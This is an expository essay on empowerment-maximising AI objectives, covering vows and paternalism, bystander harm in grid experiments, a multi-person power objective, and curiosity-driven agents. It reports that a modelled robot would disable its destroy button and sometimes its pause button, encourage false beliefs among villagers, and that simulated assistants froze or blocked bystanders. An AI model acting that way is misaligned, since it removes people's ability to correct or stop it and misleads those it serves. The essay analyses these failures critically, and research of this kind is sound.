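### Promises, vows and the end of life

The power to make promises is an option. People who can bind themselves can borrow money, go into business with a partner and marry. But once the lender has paid out, a borrower who could escape repayment would have more options. An assistant that recalculates every day how to maximize a person's options would help them make a promise one day and get out of it the next, unless losing other people's trust would remove more options than keeping their word. It would also help them break a promise to a dying friend that nobody else knows about, because they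 would lose no one's trust by breaking it.

A nun who takes a vow of poverty doesn't want the options she is giving up, and doesn't want anyone to keep them for her. An assistant that quietly put money aside in case she changed her mind would raise her empowerment but defeat the purpose of her vow. No way of counting outcomes solves this problem, because having fewer of them available is part of her aim.

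In the most serious case, raised in a comment under Cannell's post, JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. Cannell replied that an AI that cared only about that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, though by then the person might be too powerful for the AI's wishes to matter.

Cannell argued that an AI pursuing empowerment would prevent suicide, and that this counts in the goal's favour because any AI that served people's real wishes would do the same. In Cannell's example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to step in, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if he believed it would work.

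That argument is convincing for Bob because it appeals to what he wants when he is well. It is much less convincing for someone with a terminal illness who has thought about the decision for years, and several countries allow such people to choose an assisted death. The empowerment score falls to zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. JenniferRM added that an AI that resists a fall to zero would resist smaller falls too, so a person might have to bargain with it over every sacrifice.

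### Wanting what options are for

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that people want fun, and want not to suffer, as ends in themselves. Evolution may have given us these desires because they tended to make our ancestors more powerful, but that doesn't mean power is what we want. As Byrnes wrote in a comment on Cannell's post, people and animals do things for fun long before they have any reason to think it will be useful. An AI that aimed at our empowerment would therefore pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves.

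Byrnes (2022) develops the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. People gather power to get what they ultimately want, which Byrnes says includes truth, beauty, friendship, love, fun and kittens. An AI that maximises people's power helps them while they gather it, but it opposes them when they "cash in" that power for the things they want, and it has a reason to stop them wanting to do so.

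Cannell hopes that AI will first make people powerful and that they will then use the power as they like. Byrnes likes the picture but doubts that this AI would bring it about. While upgrading people's minds, it could foresee that they would later use up their power on T, and prevent this by removing their desire for T. For example, if automatic contracts could coordinate people better than trust and friendship do, the AI might install the contracts and delete the feelings, leaving people more empowered. Cannell points out that fun and friendship usually go along with empowerment. Byrnes answers that, by Goodhart's law, a stand-in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the stand-in hard.

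Byrnes also compares an AI that earns money on Monday and gives it to a person on Tuesday with one that spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, so that they earn more from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would favour the first, as we would want. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could earn the money far more effectively than a brainwashed human could. This makes brainwashing a poor way to earn money, but it could still be a good way to stop people from spending what they have.

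Cannell's other replies, which Byrnes printed alongside the objections, change the objective. One is to have the AI maximise human empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048. The AI would then have no reason to interfere with what people do with their power in 2049, and Byrnes agrees that this avoids the problem. But it doesn't help people whose plans fall before that date, such as a woman of 38 who wants a child and can't wait until 2048. Cannell would therefore replace the single date with a continuous schedule, have the AI learn from people how heavily they discount the future, and add the model of short-term wants. The AI would also use a conservative definition of the "humanity" it serves, so that it couldn't raise its score by turning people into something else.

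These changes would probably make the AI safer, but each requires information about values. Someone has to decide or learn how much a year's delay matters, which pleasures are worth a permanent loss of power, and how far a person can change and still be the same person. We can't determine from channel capacity whether someone who no longer feels friendship is still one of us. Cannell accepts that optimising only for empowerment may eventually "strip away some of our human values", though not most of them. That leaves open who would choose which values to keep.

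The division into short-term wants and long-term power also leaves out many of the things people care about most. A child, a friendship or a religious vow lasts for decades, so it isn't a short-term want, and people don't value it mainly for the options it brings. To help with aims like these, the AI would need the model of long-term values that Cannell's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

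### Protecting people from their own mistakes

Another critic of the proposal pointed out that we often restrict people's options for their own good. We put fences at the top of stairs, limit the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets to keep fingers away from live wires. The critic argued that an AI needs a model of human irrationality to recognise these as improvements, and that building one involves most of the difficulty of getting AI to do what we want.

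Cannell replied that such restrictions are empowering, because death, injury and addiction destroy far more options than a fence does. People who commit in advance to staying away from a drug can likewise end up with more options. Cannell also argued that the AI doesn't need a model of irrationality, because it should work out a child's empowerment from its own understanding of the world, which is better than the child's, and will then put up the fence.

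Suppose 16 futures are open to someone, and a drug on sale would add a 17th, addiction. If they would become addicted only by choice, the drug is one more option, and banning it lowers their empowerment from $\log_2 17 = 4.09$ bits to 4. Now suppose they have a 30% chance of becoming addicted whatever they intend. Their choice determines the outcome only 70% of the time, so their empowerment is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits, and a ban raises it to 4. A ban increases empowerment once the risk exceeds about 1.2%.

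Cannell is right that taking an option away can empower someone. But whether it does depends on how often people fail to do what they intend, so the AI needs a model of their mistakes. To justify fencing off a steep staircase, for example, it has to know that the stairs are steep and also predict that a child will accidentally fall down them.

With adults, an AI must also distinguish mistakes from choices. If 30% of people who try wine come to drink it every evening, some are trapped in the habit, while others enjoy it and would defend it. The AI will favour a ban if it assumes they are all making a mistake, and oppose one if it assumes they are all making a choice. It needs to know what these people want in order to tell the two groups apart.

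### Two ways to be paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes paternalists who judge a choice by the person's own point of view, including that of their "true" or "ideal" self, from those who judge it by an outside standard. Treating Bob is internal paternalism. Keeping the adoption papers from the couple is external, because the assistant replaces their view of what matters with a count of outcomes.

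In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people choose so irrationally that they often undercut their own goals, and that governments could in many cases serve those goals better by stopping them. Her argument might justify a ban on the drug, but it doesn't support an assistant that blocks an adoption without knowing the couple's goals, because she defends interference as a way to help people reach their goals.

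An assistant that infers goals can make the opposite mistake. It might see a sixteen-year-old practising the violin for hours, conclude that they want to be a musician, book extra lessons and stop mentioning other courses, when the teenager was only preparing for a single exam. A year later, the teenager plays even more, and the assistant takes this as confirmation, although it arranged most of that year itself. The empowering assistant would have kept the other courses open, but this would have hindered a teenager who really wanted to give up everything else for the violin.

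*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of the user's longer-term good. It also asks who has the standing to define that good: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. Designers can hardly avoid these questions when they train an AI to promote flourishing. If they choose empowerment instead, they still answer them by picking a state description and a time horizon, but users are less likely to notice.

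An assistant could also ask people to confirm an order before it does something irreversible. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts that an AI with its objective would sometimes do this, partly in case they gave the order by mistake and partly because waiting leaves them in control for longer. It would eventually obey, because the objective counts the goals people can reach, and they can't reach a goal if the AI never carries out the order. In the paper's numerical example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and has to confirm the order once.

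This would get the adoption papers signed after one extra question. But the formal result assumes an AI that gives no weight to the person's later power, so it doesn't rule out stalling by an AI that looks further ahead. In the paper, the AI is also expected to give people things they could hurt themselves with only if it thinks they most probably won't, so it again has to predict what they will do.

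### Keeping options open while aims are uncertain

The best argument for an empowering assistant is that it may not know what a person wants, and the person may not know either. Suppose an assistant could enrol a student in medicine or law now, or keep both places open for a year while the student finds out which they prefer. The right course is worth 10 to the student and the wrong one 2, and a year's delay subtracts 1 from that value. If the assistant is 60% sure that medicine is the right course, enrolling the student in it now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, while waiting is worth 9. If it is 95% sure, enrolling now is worth 9.6 on average and waiting is worth 9. It should wait if it is less than 87.5% sure.

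Keeping both places open is a fair default because it doesn't favour medicine over law, and a wrong guess could deprive the student of a career. Similarly, members of Catholic religious orders spend at least three years under temporary vows before they take permanent ones. But once the student is sure, keeping the other place open is worth nothing to them, while an assistant that maximises empowerment would still value it just as much. Calculating whether to wait also requires figures for how much a wrong choice and a lost year would matter, and those come from the student's values.

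Changing values strengthen the case for keeping options open. Few people want at fifty exactly what they wanted at twenty, and the options they gave up at twenty may no longer be available. Cannell argues that an AI that properly accounted for these changes would have to treat people's future aims as almost completely unknown, and that helping someone with unknown aims amounts to empowering them. But this is close to the assumption of uniform rewards discussed earlier, which is no more realistic for people thirty years from now than for people today. And if the AI can influence how people's values change, it can't treat those changes as a source of uncertainty independent of its own actions.

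*A Fair Objective* suggests a compromise in which the AI starts with no view about a person's goals and gradually forms one from evidence, giving more weight to the goals the person seems to have. The AI's designers would set how fast it learns and how fast it forgets, and these rates would determine how long the nun must have wanted her vow before the AI stops saving money for her.

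## Whose empowerment counts when there are several people

An assistant that empowers one person usually works in places that other people share. Suppose a manager's AI assistant keeps the manager's week flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms early. This gives the manager more options but leaves the rest of the team with fewer. Claire Yang and colleagues use a similar example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The assistant's objective gives the team no weight, so it can disempower them without being designed to harm them, and it may not know what they want.

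The team members are bystanders, people the assistant affects but was not trained to serve. In the earlier experiments, the only others present, if any, were enemies or pursuers, so they couldn't show what happens to bystanders.

### Measuring what a bystander loses

Yang and colleagues compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant, which in their experiments acts at random. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, once with each assistant. The difference is the bystander's disempowerment:

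$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

Suppose a bystander can leave a room by either of two exits, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment at each of ten steps. If the trained assistant parks a trolley in one exit for the last six steps, the bystander has 0 bits at each of those steps. Ignoring the weights, the bystander's total falls from 10 bits to 4, so the assistant has disempowered them by 6 bits.

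The paper also proves a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, four extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits outweigh gains of up to 1.5 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it places the source of the harm in the assistant's choices, such as blocking a narrow doorway, rather than in the doorway itself.

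### Four hundred small grids

The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander were programs that each planned a path to its own goal cell. When one reached its goal, the goal moved to another cell. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The weakest had a body on the grid and could push boxes next to it. The second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

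On each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. They call the second method goal inference, although an appendix says that this assistant observes the user's goal. These are the shares of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
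|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The rates near one half are also hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would leave them worse off than the random assistant would in about half the layouts. The 96% is far above that level. The 27% and 31% are well below it, so with the two more powerful assistants, maximising the user's empowerment usually left the bystander no worse off than random behaviour did.

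Recordings from the worst layouts show several ways to disempower someone. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another assistant, which could also pull boxes, built a narrow passage out of them and waited inside until the user came that way, though it didn't do this in every training run.

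In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box. This counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not have disempowered the bystander. The choice of reference therefore determines whether failing to help someone counts as harming them, which people disagree about.

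### Why the empowering assistant rarely froze anyone

The assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated these movements as noise that interfered with the goal, and that freezing the bystander removed the noise. The empowering assistant estimated the user's options by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random. Yang and colleagues think its estimates therefore already accounted for the movements, which gave it less reason to stop them.

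This explanation may not hold in other settings. Someone who moves at random still adds noise, which lowers empowerment. In the earlier four-door corridor example, an AI gained 1.55 bits by locking out a person whose choices it counted as noise. An assistant that maximised a user's empowerment could gain in the same way by locking out the user's colleagues. On these grids, the assistant looked only three steps ahead, and a single person wandering at random for three steps rarely blocks anyone. In a crowded corridor, or if the assistant looked further ahead, freezing people might raise the user's empowerment.

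The estimate of empowerment could also understate the bystander's loss. It tries each of a person's possible first moves, moves everyone, including the assistant, at random for the remaining two steps, and records where the person ends up. If the assistant is guarding a door, the estimate therefore includes cases where it moves away, even if it would actually stay.

The layouts were also unusual. The program that generated them boxed the user in at the start and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user needed help and the bystander could be made worse off. The simulated people never adapted, whereas a real colleague who kept losing the meeting room would complain or start booking earlier. The percentages show that the problem can arise in many layouts, but they don't measure how often it would arise in an office.

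### Adding the two scores together

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Tessa van der Heiden and others had proposed this idea in 2020 for teams of cooperating agents. Yang's team tested the assistant on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal.

An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a much higher rate than in any row of the table for the same objective. The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user fewer than with the user-only assistant. A user who paid for a personal assistant might object to that trade-off, even if a bystander stuck behind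 the box might think it fair.

Equal weights are one possible answer, though according to the paper there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Maximising a sum of bits can also lead to harsh exchanges. Suppose Ann has 32 options (5 bits) and Ben has 2 (1 bit), for a total of 6 bits. If the assistant takes one of Ben's options, he has no choice left and the total falls to 5 bits. If it also doubles Ann's options to 64, the total returns to 6 bits, and a 65th option for Ann makes it higher than before the exchange.

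### From goals to everyone's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, design an objective that would resist such exchanges. It covers any number of people and builds a single score in stages.

The first stage calculates how well a person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals if they were pursuing it. A goal is a set of states of the world that the person might want. The capability $C_h(g)$ of person $h$ for goal $g$ is the probability of reaching it, multiplied by $\gamma_h$ for each step it takes. If someone has a 90% chance of reaching the library in two steps and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the capability is 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88. The robot needs a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal, including their mistakes.

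The next stage combines a person's capabilities into their individual power:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment in a world without randomness. The exponent $\zeta$, which must be above 1, favours reliable options. Suppose Carla can choose between two certain outcomes. Dev can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, so he can get any of four outcomes with probability one half. With $\zeta = 1$, each person would have 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, Carla still has 1 bit, but Dev's four squared probabilities add up to 1, which gives him 0 bits.

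Individual power then goes into a total for everyone at the present moment,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, which the minus sign turns into a large penalty. A very powerful person adds almost nothing, so making them more powerful hardly reduces the penalty.

The last stage covers the future:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}.$$

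The formula turns each moment's total into a penalty that grows as power falls. It adds up these penalties over time, with later ones counting less, and averages over the possible futures. If $\eta = \rho = 1$ and there is no discounting, a total of 2 bits in each of two years gives $L = -\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = 1$. A total of 0 bits in one year and 4 in the other has the same average but gives $L = -\log_2(1 + 1/16) \approx -0.09$, so the robot prefers the steady 2 bits.

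### The value questions behind the axioms

Heitzig and Potham chose these formulas by stating axioms, many borrowed from welfare economics, and proving which formulas satisfy them. Most of the axioms are value judgments.

One axiom is that the total depends on how much power people have and not on who has it, so no user can be favoured. Another, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total, provided the stronger person still has at least as much as the other. This is more demanding than it sounds because power is counted in bits. If Ann has 64 attainable goals and Ben has 4, moving one bit leaves Ann with 32 and Ben with 8. The total improves even though Ann loses 32 goals and Ben gains only 4.

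Another axiom is that goals count equally, apart from differences in how attainable they are. This keeps the assumption that made counting options controversial, because a place on a transplant list and a place in a car park each count as one goal.

For time and uncertainty, the axioms leave three families of formulas. One is indifferent to uneven power, one favours it and one penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the third because they want the robot to reduce unevenness and uncertainty. They openly call the remaining numbers "normative parameters":

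| Parameter | What it decides | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | How much a delay reduces a person's capability | Distant goals count for more |
| $\zeta$ | Few reliable options or many uncertain ones | Reliability counts for more |
| $\xi$ | How to share power between people | The least powerful get more protection |
| $\gamma_r$ | Power now or power later | The future counts for more |
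| $\eta$ | Steady power or power that rises and falls | Steadiness counts for more |
| $\rho$ | How to treat uncertain futures | Certainty counts for more |

The order of the stages also matters. The main formula combines people first and then moments. Suppose Ann has 3 bits and Ben none this year, and next year they swap. The formula gives this the same score as Ann having 3 bits and Ben none in both years, because each year's total doesn't depend on who has the power. An appendix to *A Fair Objective* describes the opposite order, which starts with each person's lifetime power. With suitable parameters, that version scores taking turns higher. Heitzig and Potham kept the first order mostly for practical reasons, such as being able to talk about the power of the present generation.

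### Protecting a person's last choice

The parameter $\xi$ determines how much the robot may take from one person to benefit others. Suppose $\xi = 2$ and four people each have 1 bit, a choice between two goals. Each contributes $2^{-2} = 1/4$ to the sum, so the sum is 1 and the total is $P = 0$. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person alone contributes $2^0 = 1$. The other three each contribute more than 0 however many goals they gain, so the sum stays above 1, $P$ stays below 0, and no gain to them can make up for the loss.

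In general, this protection holds against up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people who start with 1 bit each. When $\xi = 2$, the limit is three people, and even unlimited gains for them could not outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. With four, a fairly modest gain is enough. The sum starts at 5/4, and if the robot takes one person's last choice and raises the other four from two goals each to five, it falls to 1 + 4/25 = 1.16, which counts as an improvement.

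Gains to people who start with more power count for less. If the others have eight goals each, it takes at least 49 of them to justify the same loss, even with unlimited gains. A city has more people than that, so the loss could still be justified there. A designer would have to set $\xi$ to about 33 to protect one person's last bit from being traded for gains to eight billion others who start with 1 bit, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

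An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), sets $\xi$ to 1, which protects the last bit against gains to only one other person. The 2026 paper leaves the value open. It acknowledges that its aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

### How many options to offer

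An assistant that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot would not, because it expects people to make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. They assume the same noisy rationality as the theorem that links empowerment to reward, with $\beta_h$ in place of $\beta$. Someone who wants one particular item from a menu of $k$ picks it with probability

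$$\frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h} + k - 1}.$$

With $\beta_h = 2$, the person picks the right option 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% of the time from a menu of six, and only about 10% of the time from a remote control with 64 channels.

Individual power is highest when the number of options, $k$, is roughly $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 6.4, so the robot would offer about six options. Six options give 1.09 bits of power and two give 0.63. The 64 channels give −0.50 bits, which is less than the 0 bits from a television stuck on one channel.

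The result depends heavily on both $\zeta$ and $\beta_h$. Lowering $\zeta$ to 1.5 doubles the size of the best menu to about thirteen options. The robot would offer about nineteen options to someone with $\beta_h = 3$, but only two to someone with $\beta_h = 1$. Someone the robot wrongly judged to be confused would get a much shorter menu, and might never find out what was missing from it. The formula for mistakes is also crude because it treats choice as a kind of lottery, when people with 64 channels usually remember numbers, search, or ask for the sports channel.

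### What such a robot would probably do

The rest of the predicted behaviour, much of it welcome, also comes from small mathematical models or informal reasoning. People can plan better when they know how a robot will respond, so the robot would make binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons truthfully. It would tend to follow social norms that help people coordinate. It would usually divide money or other resources equally, except where power rises very steeply with resources.

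Its response to being switched off is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. It usually leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will press it too often. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot keeps the pause button working only if it predicts that the person will press it less than about one time in eleven. So a person who often wanted to pause the robot would be unable to, and greater dependence on the robot would lower the rate of pausing at which it disables the button.

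The robot might also encourage false beliefs. Suppose the households in a village share a well, and each saves water only if it expects its neighbours to do so. The robot could keep the well full by telling every household that the others were saving, whether or not they were. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this with a penalty for gaps between what people believe about each other and what they actually do.

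They also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research, for instance, it may understand findings that nobody else can use. The score counts only human power, so a growing gap between the robot and people does not by itself lower it.

The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power. This reasoning assumes that the score is right. People want an off switch partly in case the score is wrong, and a robot that disables the switch because doing so raises the score removes that safeguard.

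Heitzig and Potham do guard against errors in another way. Their robot maximises the score only softly, which means it prefers higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. A further parameter, $\beta_r$, sets the strength of this preference. With $\beta_r = 5$, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores 1 bit less. In a seminar talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig says a robot that fully maximised the score would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its model of the world and to this definition of power. Soft maximisation is meant to allow for mistakes in either. It makes extreme behaviour less certain, but a robot that scores disabling a button far above its other actions will still probably disable it.

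### Tests so far

No published experiment appears to test the score with several people. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The task was easy for this kind of objective because the possible goals were the open cells, as in Du and colleagues' block puzzle. With only one human, the experiment could not test how the robot shares power between people, which is the main thing the score adds to earlier work.

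The 2026 paper announces a companion paper with scalable methods and empirical tests, and calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail. A related paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), appeared in November. It compares channel capacity with individual power, but it also deals with a single human. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. A robot can either help them reach a goal or give them a board with seven switches that affect none of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so the board offers 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Helping offers 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore hand over the board, although it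 gives the person no way to reach any goal.

The two measures also diverge in environments that were not designed to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test favoured agreement between the measures, because every outcome was a possible goal and so no influence was wasted.

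These results support scoring people's power by goals, but the appendix to *A Fair Objective* warns that the list of goals can distort the score if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. With several people, the distortion also affects who gets help. Suppose the list contains 32 pieces that a violinist could play, but only two goals for a monk, prayer and work. Both people can do everything they want, yet the violinist scores 5 bits and the monk scores 1. An inequality-averse robot would then try to give the monk more options, even if that left the violinist with fewer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself, and they announce a further paper on how an AI could exploit the choice of goals.

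### Who is on the list of people?

Yang and colleagues' assistant counts only its user's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts every human in its model equally, which would be odd in a personal assistant, since its owner would get no more priority than a stranger. They mention a compromise in which a robot serves its owner but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power overall. The meeting-room assistant could then still book rooms, as long as the bookings were not expected to reduce that total. But one colleague could still lose power if others gained enough, and they also note that sometimes no action might satisfy a limit of this kind.

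Someone also has to decide who belongs in the model. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human and over population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Their formulas take the list of people as given. If a designer let the list change, each additional person with limited power would lower the score. For example, the four people with 1 bit each and $\xi = 2$ have a total of 0. A newborn child who can't yet attain any goal by choice adds a fifth term of 1, and the total drops to −1. If one of the four dies instead and the designer removes them from the list, the total rises to 0.42.

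A robot with that version of the score would have a reason to discourage births and to let people die. If the dead stay on the list at 0 bits, the robot instead has a reason to keep people alive, since the death then lowers the total to −0.81. Listing future people at 0 bits before they are born gives it a reason to encourage births, because the total rises as soon as they can choose anything. But then the designer has to decide how many possible people to list, and each counts as having no power until they are born.

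## Curiosity rewards and what curious agents do

A curiosity reward depends on how well an agent predicts what happens next, whereas empowerment depends on what the agent could make happen. Designers mostly use curiosity where the ordinary reward is rare. For example, a robot that earns a point only at the exit of a maze learns nothing from that reward until it stumbles on the exit, but a curiosity reward lets it learn in the meantime. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) includes prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress as curiosity signals. The differences between them matter most when part of the world is random.

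### The curiosity loop

A well-known version comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their agent sees only the screen of a video game and repeats five steps:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current screen $s_t$ into a list of 288 numbers, its features, written $\phi(s_t)$.
2. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as moving forward.
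3. A second network, the forward model, uses the features and the action to predict the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The next screen appears, the encoder computes its real features, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the squared error of the prediction:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale.

5. Training adjusts the forward model to make smaller errors, and adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward.

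The two adjustments in the last step work against each other. As the forward model improves, the agent stops getting much reward in familiar places and has to go elsewhere to find errors. By the hundredth visit, a corridor that gave a large reward at first gives almost none.

The encoder is meant to keep irrelevant errors out of the reward. Leaves moving in a breeze are almost impossible to predict pixel by pixel, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch a tree indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues trained the encoder to work out, from two successive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. Moving leaves don't help with this task, so this training tends to leave them out of the features.

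### Doom and Mario

In a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, agents scored one point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When they started 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious agent succeeded every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs.

Pathak and colleagues then filled 40% of the screen with white noise. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score from the 270-step start. A version that predicted pixels had succeeded from this start without the noise, but did much worse with it.

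In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no points, but it still got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps getting killed sees only a small part of the game, which it soon predicts well. The agent got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, and an agent that falls in gets no sign of anything on the other side.

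The reward can also run out. When an agent trained on the first level played the third without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its behaviour gradually deteriorated.

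### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They used game scores only to measure what the agents had learned. Curious agents scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when their encoders were trained as Pathak and colleagues had proposed, and in 70% when the encoder was an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained with more computing power discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis-like game Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

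In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do even worse than agents that acted at random, but in others they came close to agents trained on the game's score.

Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, shows how this can happen. Each brick the agent knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall comes back, and the agent has seen it many times. Hitting bricks and staying alive therefore both lead to more prediction error, although neither is part of the reward.

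Burda and colleagues took care not to reward survival by accident. Most training programs tell the agent when an episode ends and count no reward after that point. Under this rule, an agent that received one point for every step it was alive would learn to play Breakout well, because longer games score higher. If it lost a point for every step, it would try to die quickly. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so that death was just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

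The agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already predicted well. Whether a curious agent avoids death therefore depends on how the game restarts. In Crafter, the survival game Ji and colleagues used to test their empowerment method, a dead player reappears in a newly generated world, so a curious agent might find more to predict after dying than before.

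Burda and colleagues think game design also contributed to the good scores, because designers lead players through a series of new challenges and put points along the way. In Mario, moving right leads to both unfamiliar scenery and the end of the level. The designers had already decided what was worth doing and made it interesting, so an agent that looked for novelty tended to find points as well.

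Much useful work is not designed to hold human attention. A warehouse robot is most useful when it is packing its thousandth identical box, but by then its prediction error is close to zero, and so is its curiosity reward. It would get far more reward for dropping a crate of glasses. The scores are good evidence that curiosity can teach skills in environments built to hold human attention, but weak evidence that it can do so in a warehouse.

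### The noisy television

Some outcomes stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. Burda and colleagues tested how such outcomes affect curious agents, using a maze with a reward in the farthest room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

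The encoder from the Doom experiments does not solve this problem. It can ignore noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but a change of channel shows that the agent has just used the remote, so the encoder's features are likely to include the picture on the screen.

In a second paper from 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict. A network $f$ with random, fixed settings turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to imitate it. The reward is the error of the imitation:

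$$r = \left\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\right\|^2.$$

The numbers $f$ outputs have no meaning in themselves, but they are always the same for the same screen. A large error usually means that the agent has seen few screens like this one.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles in between. Here the agents received the game's points as well as any curiosity reward. These are their average scores in four games:

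| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
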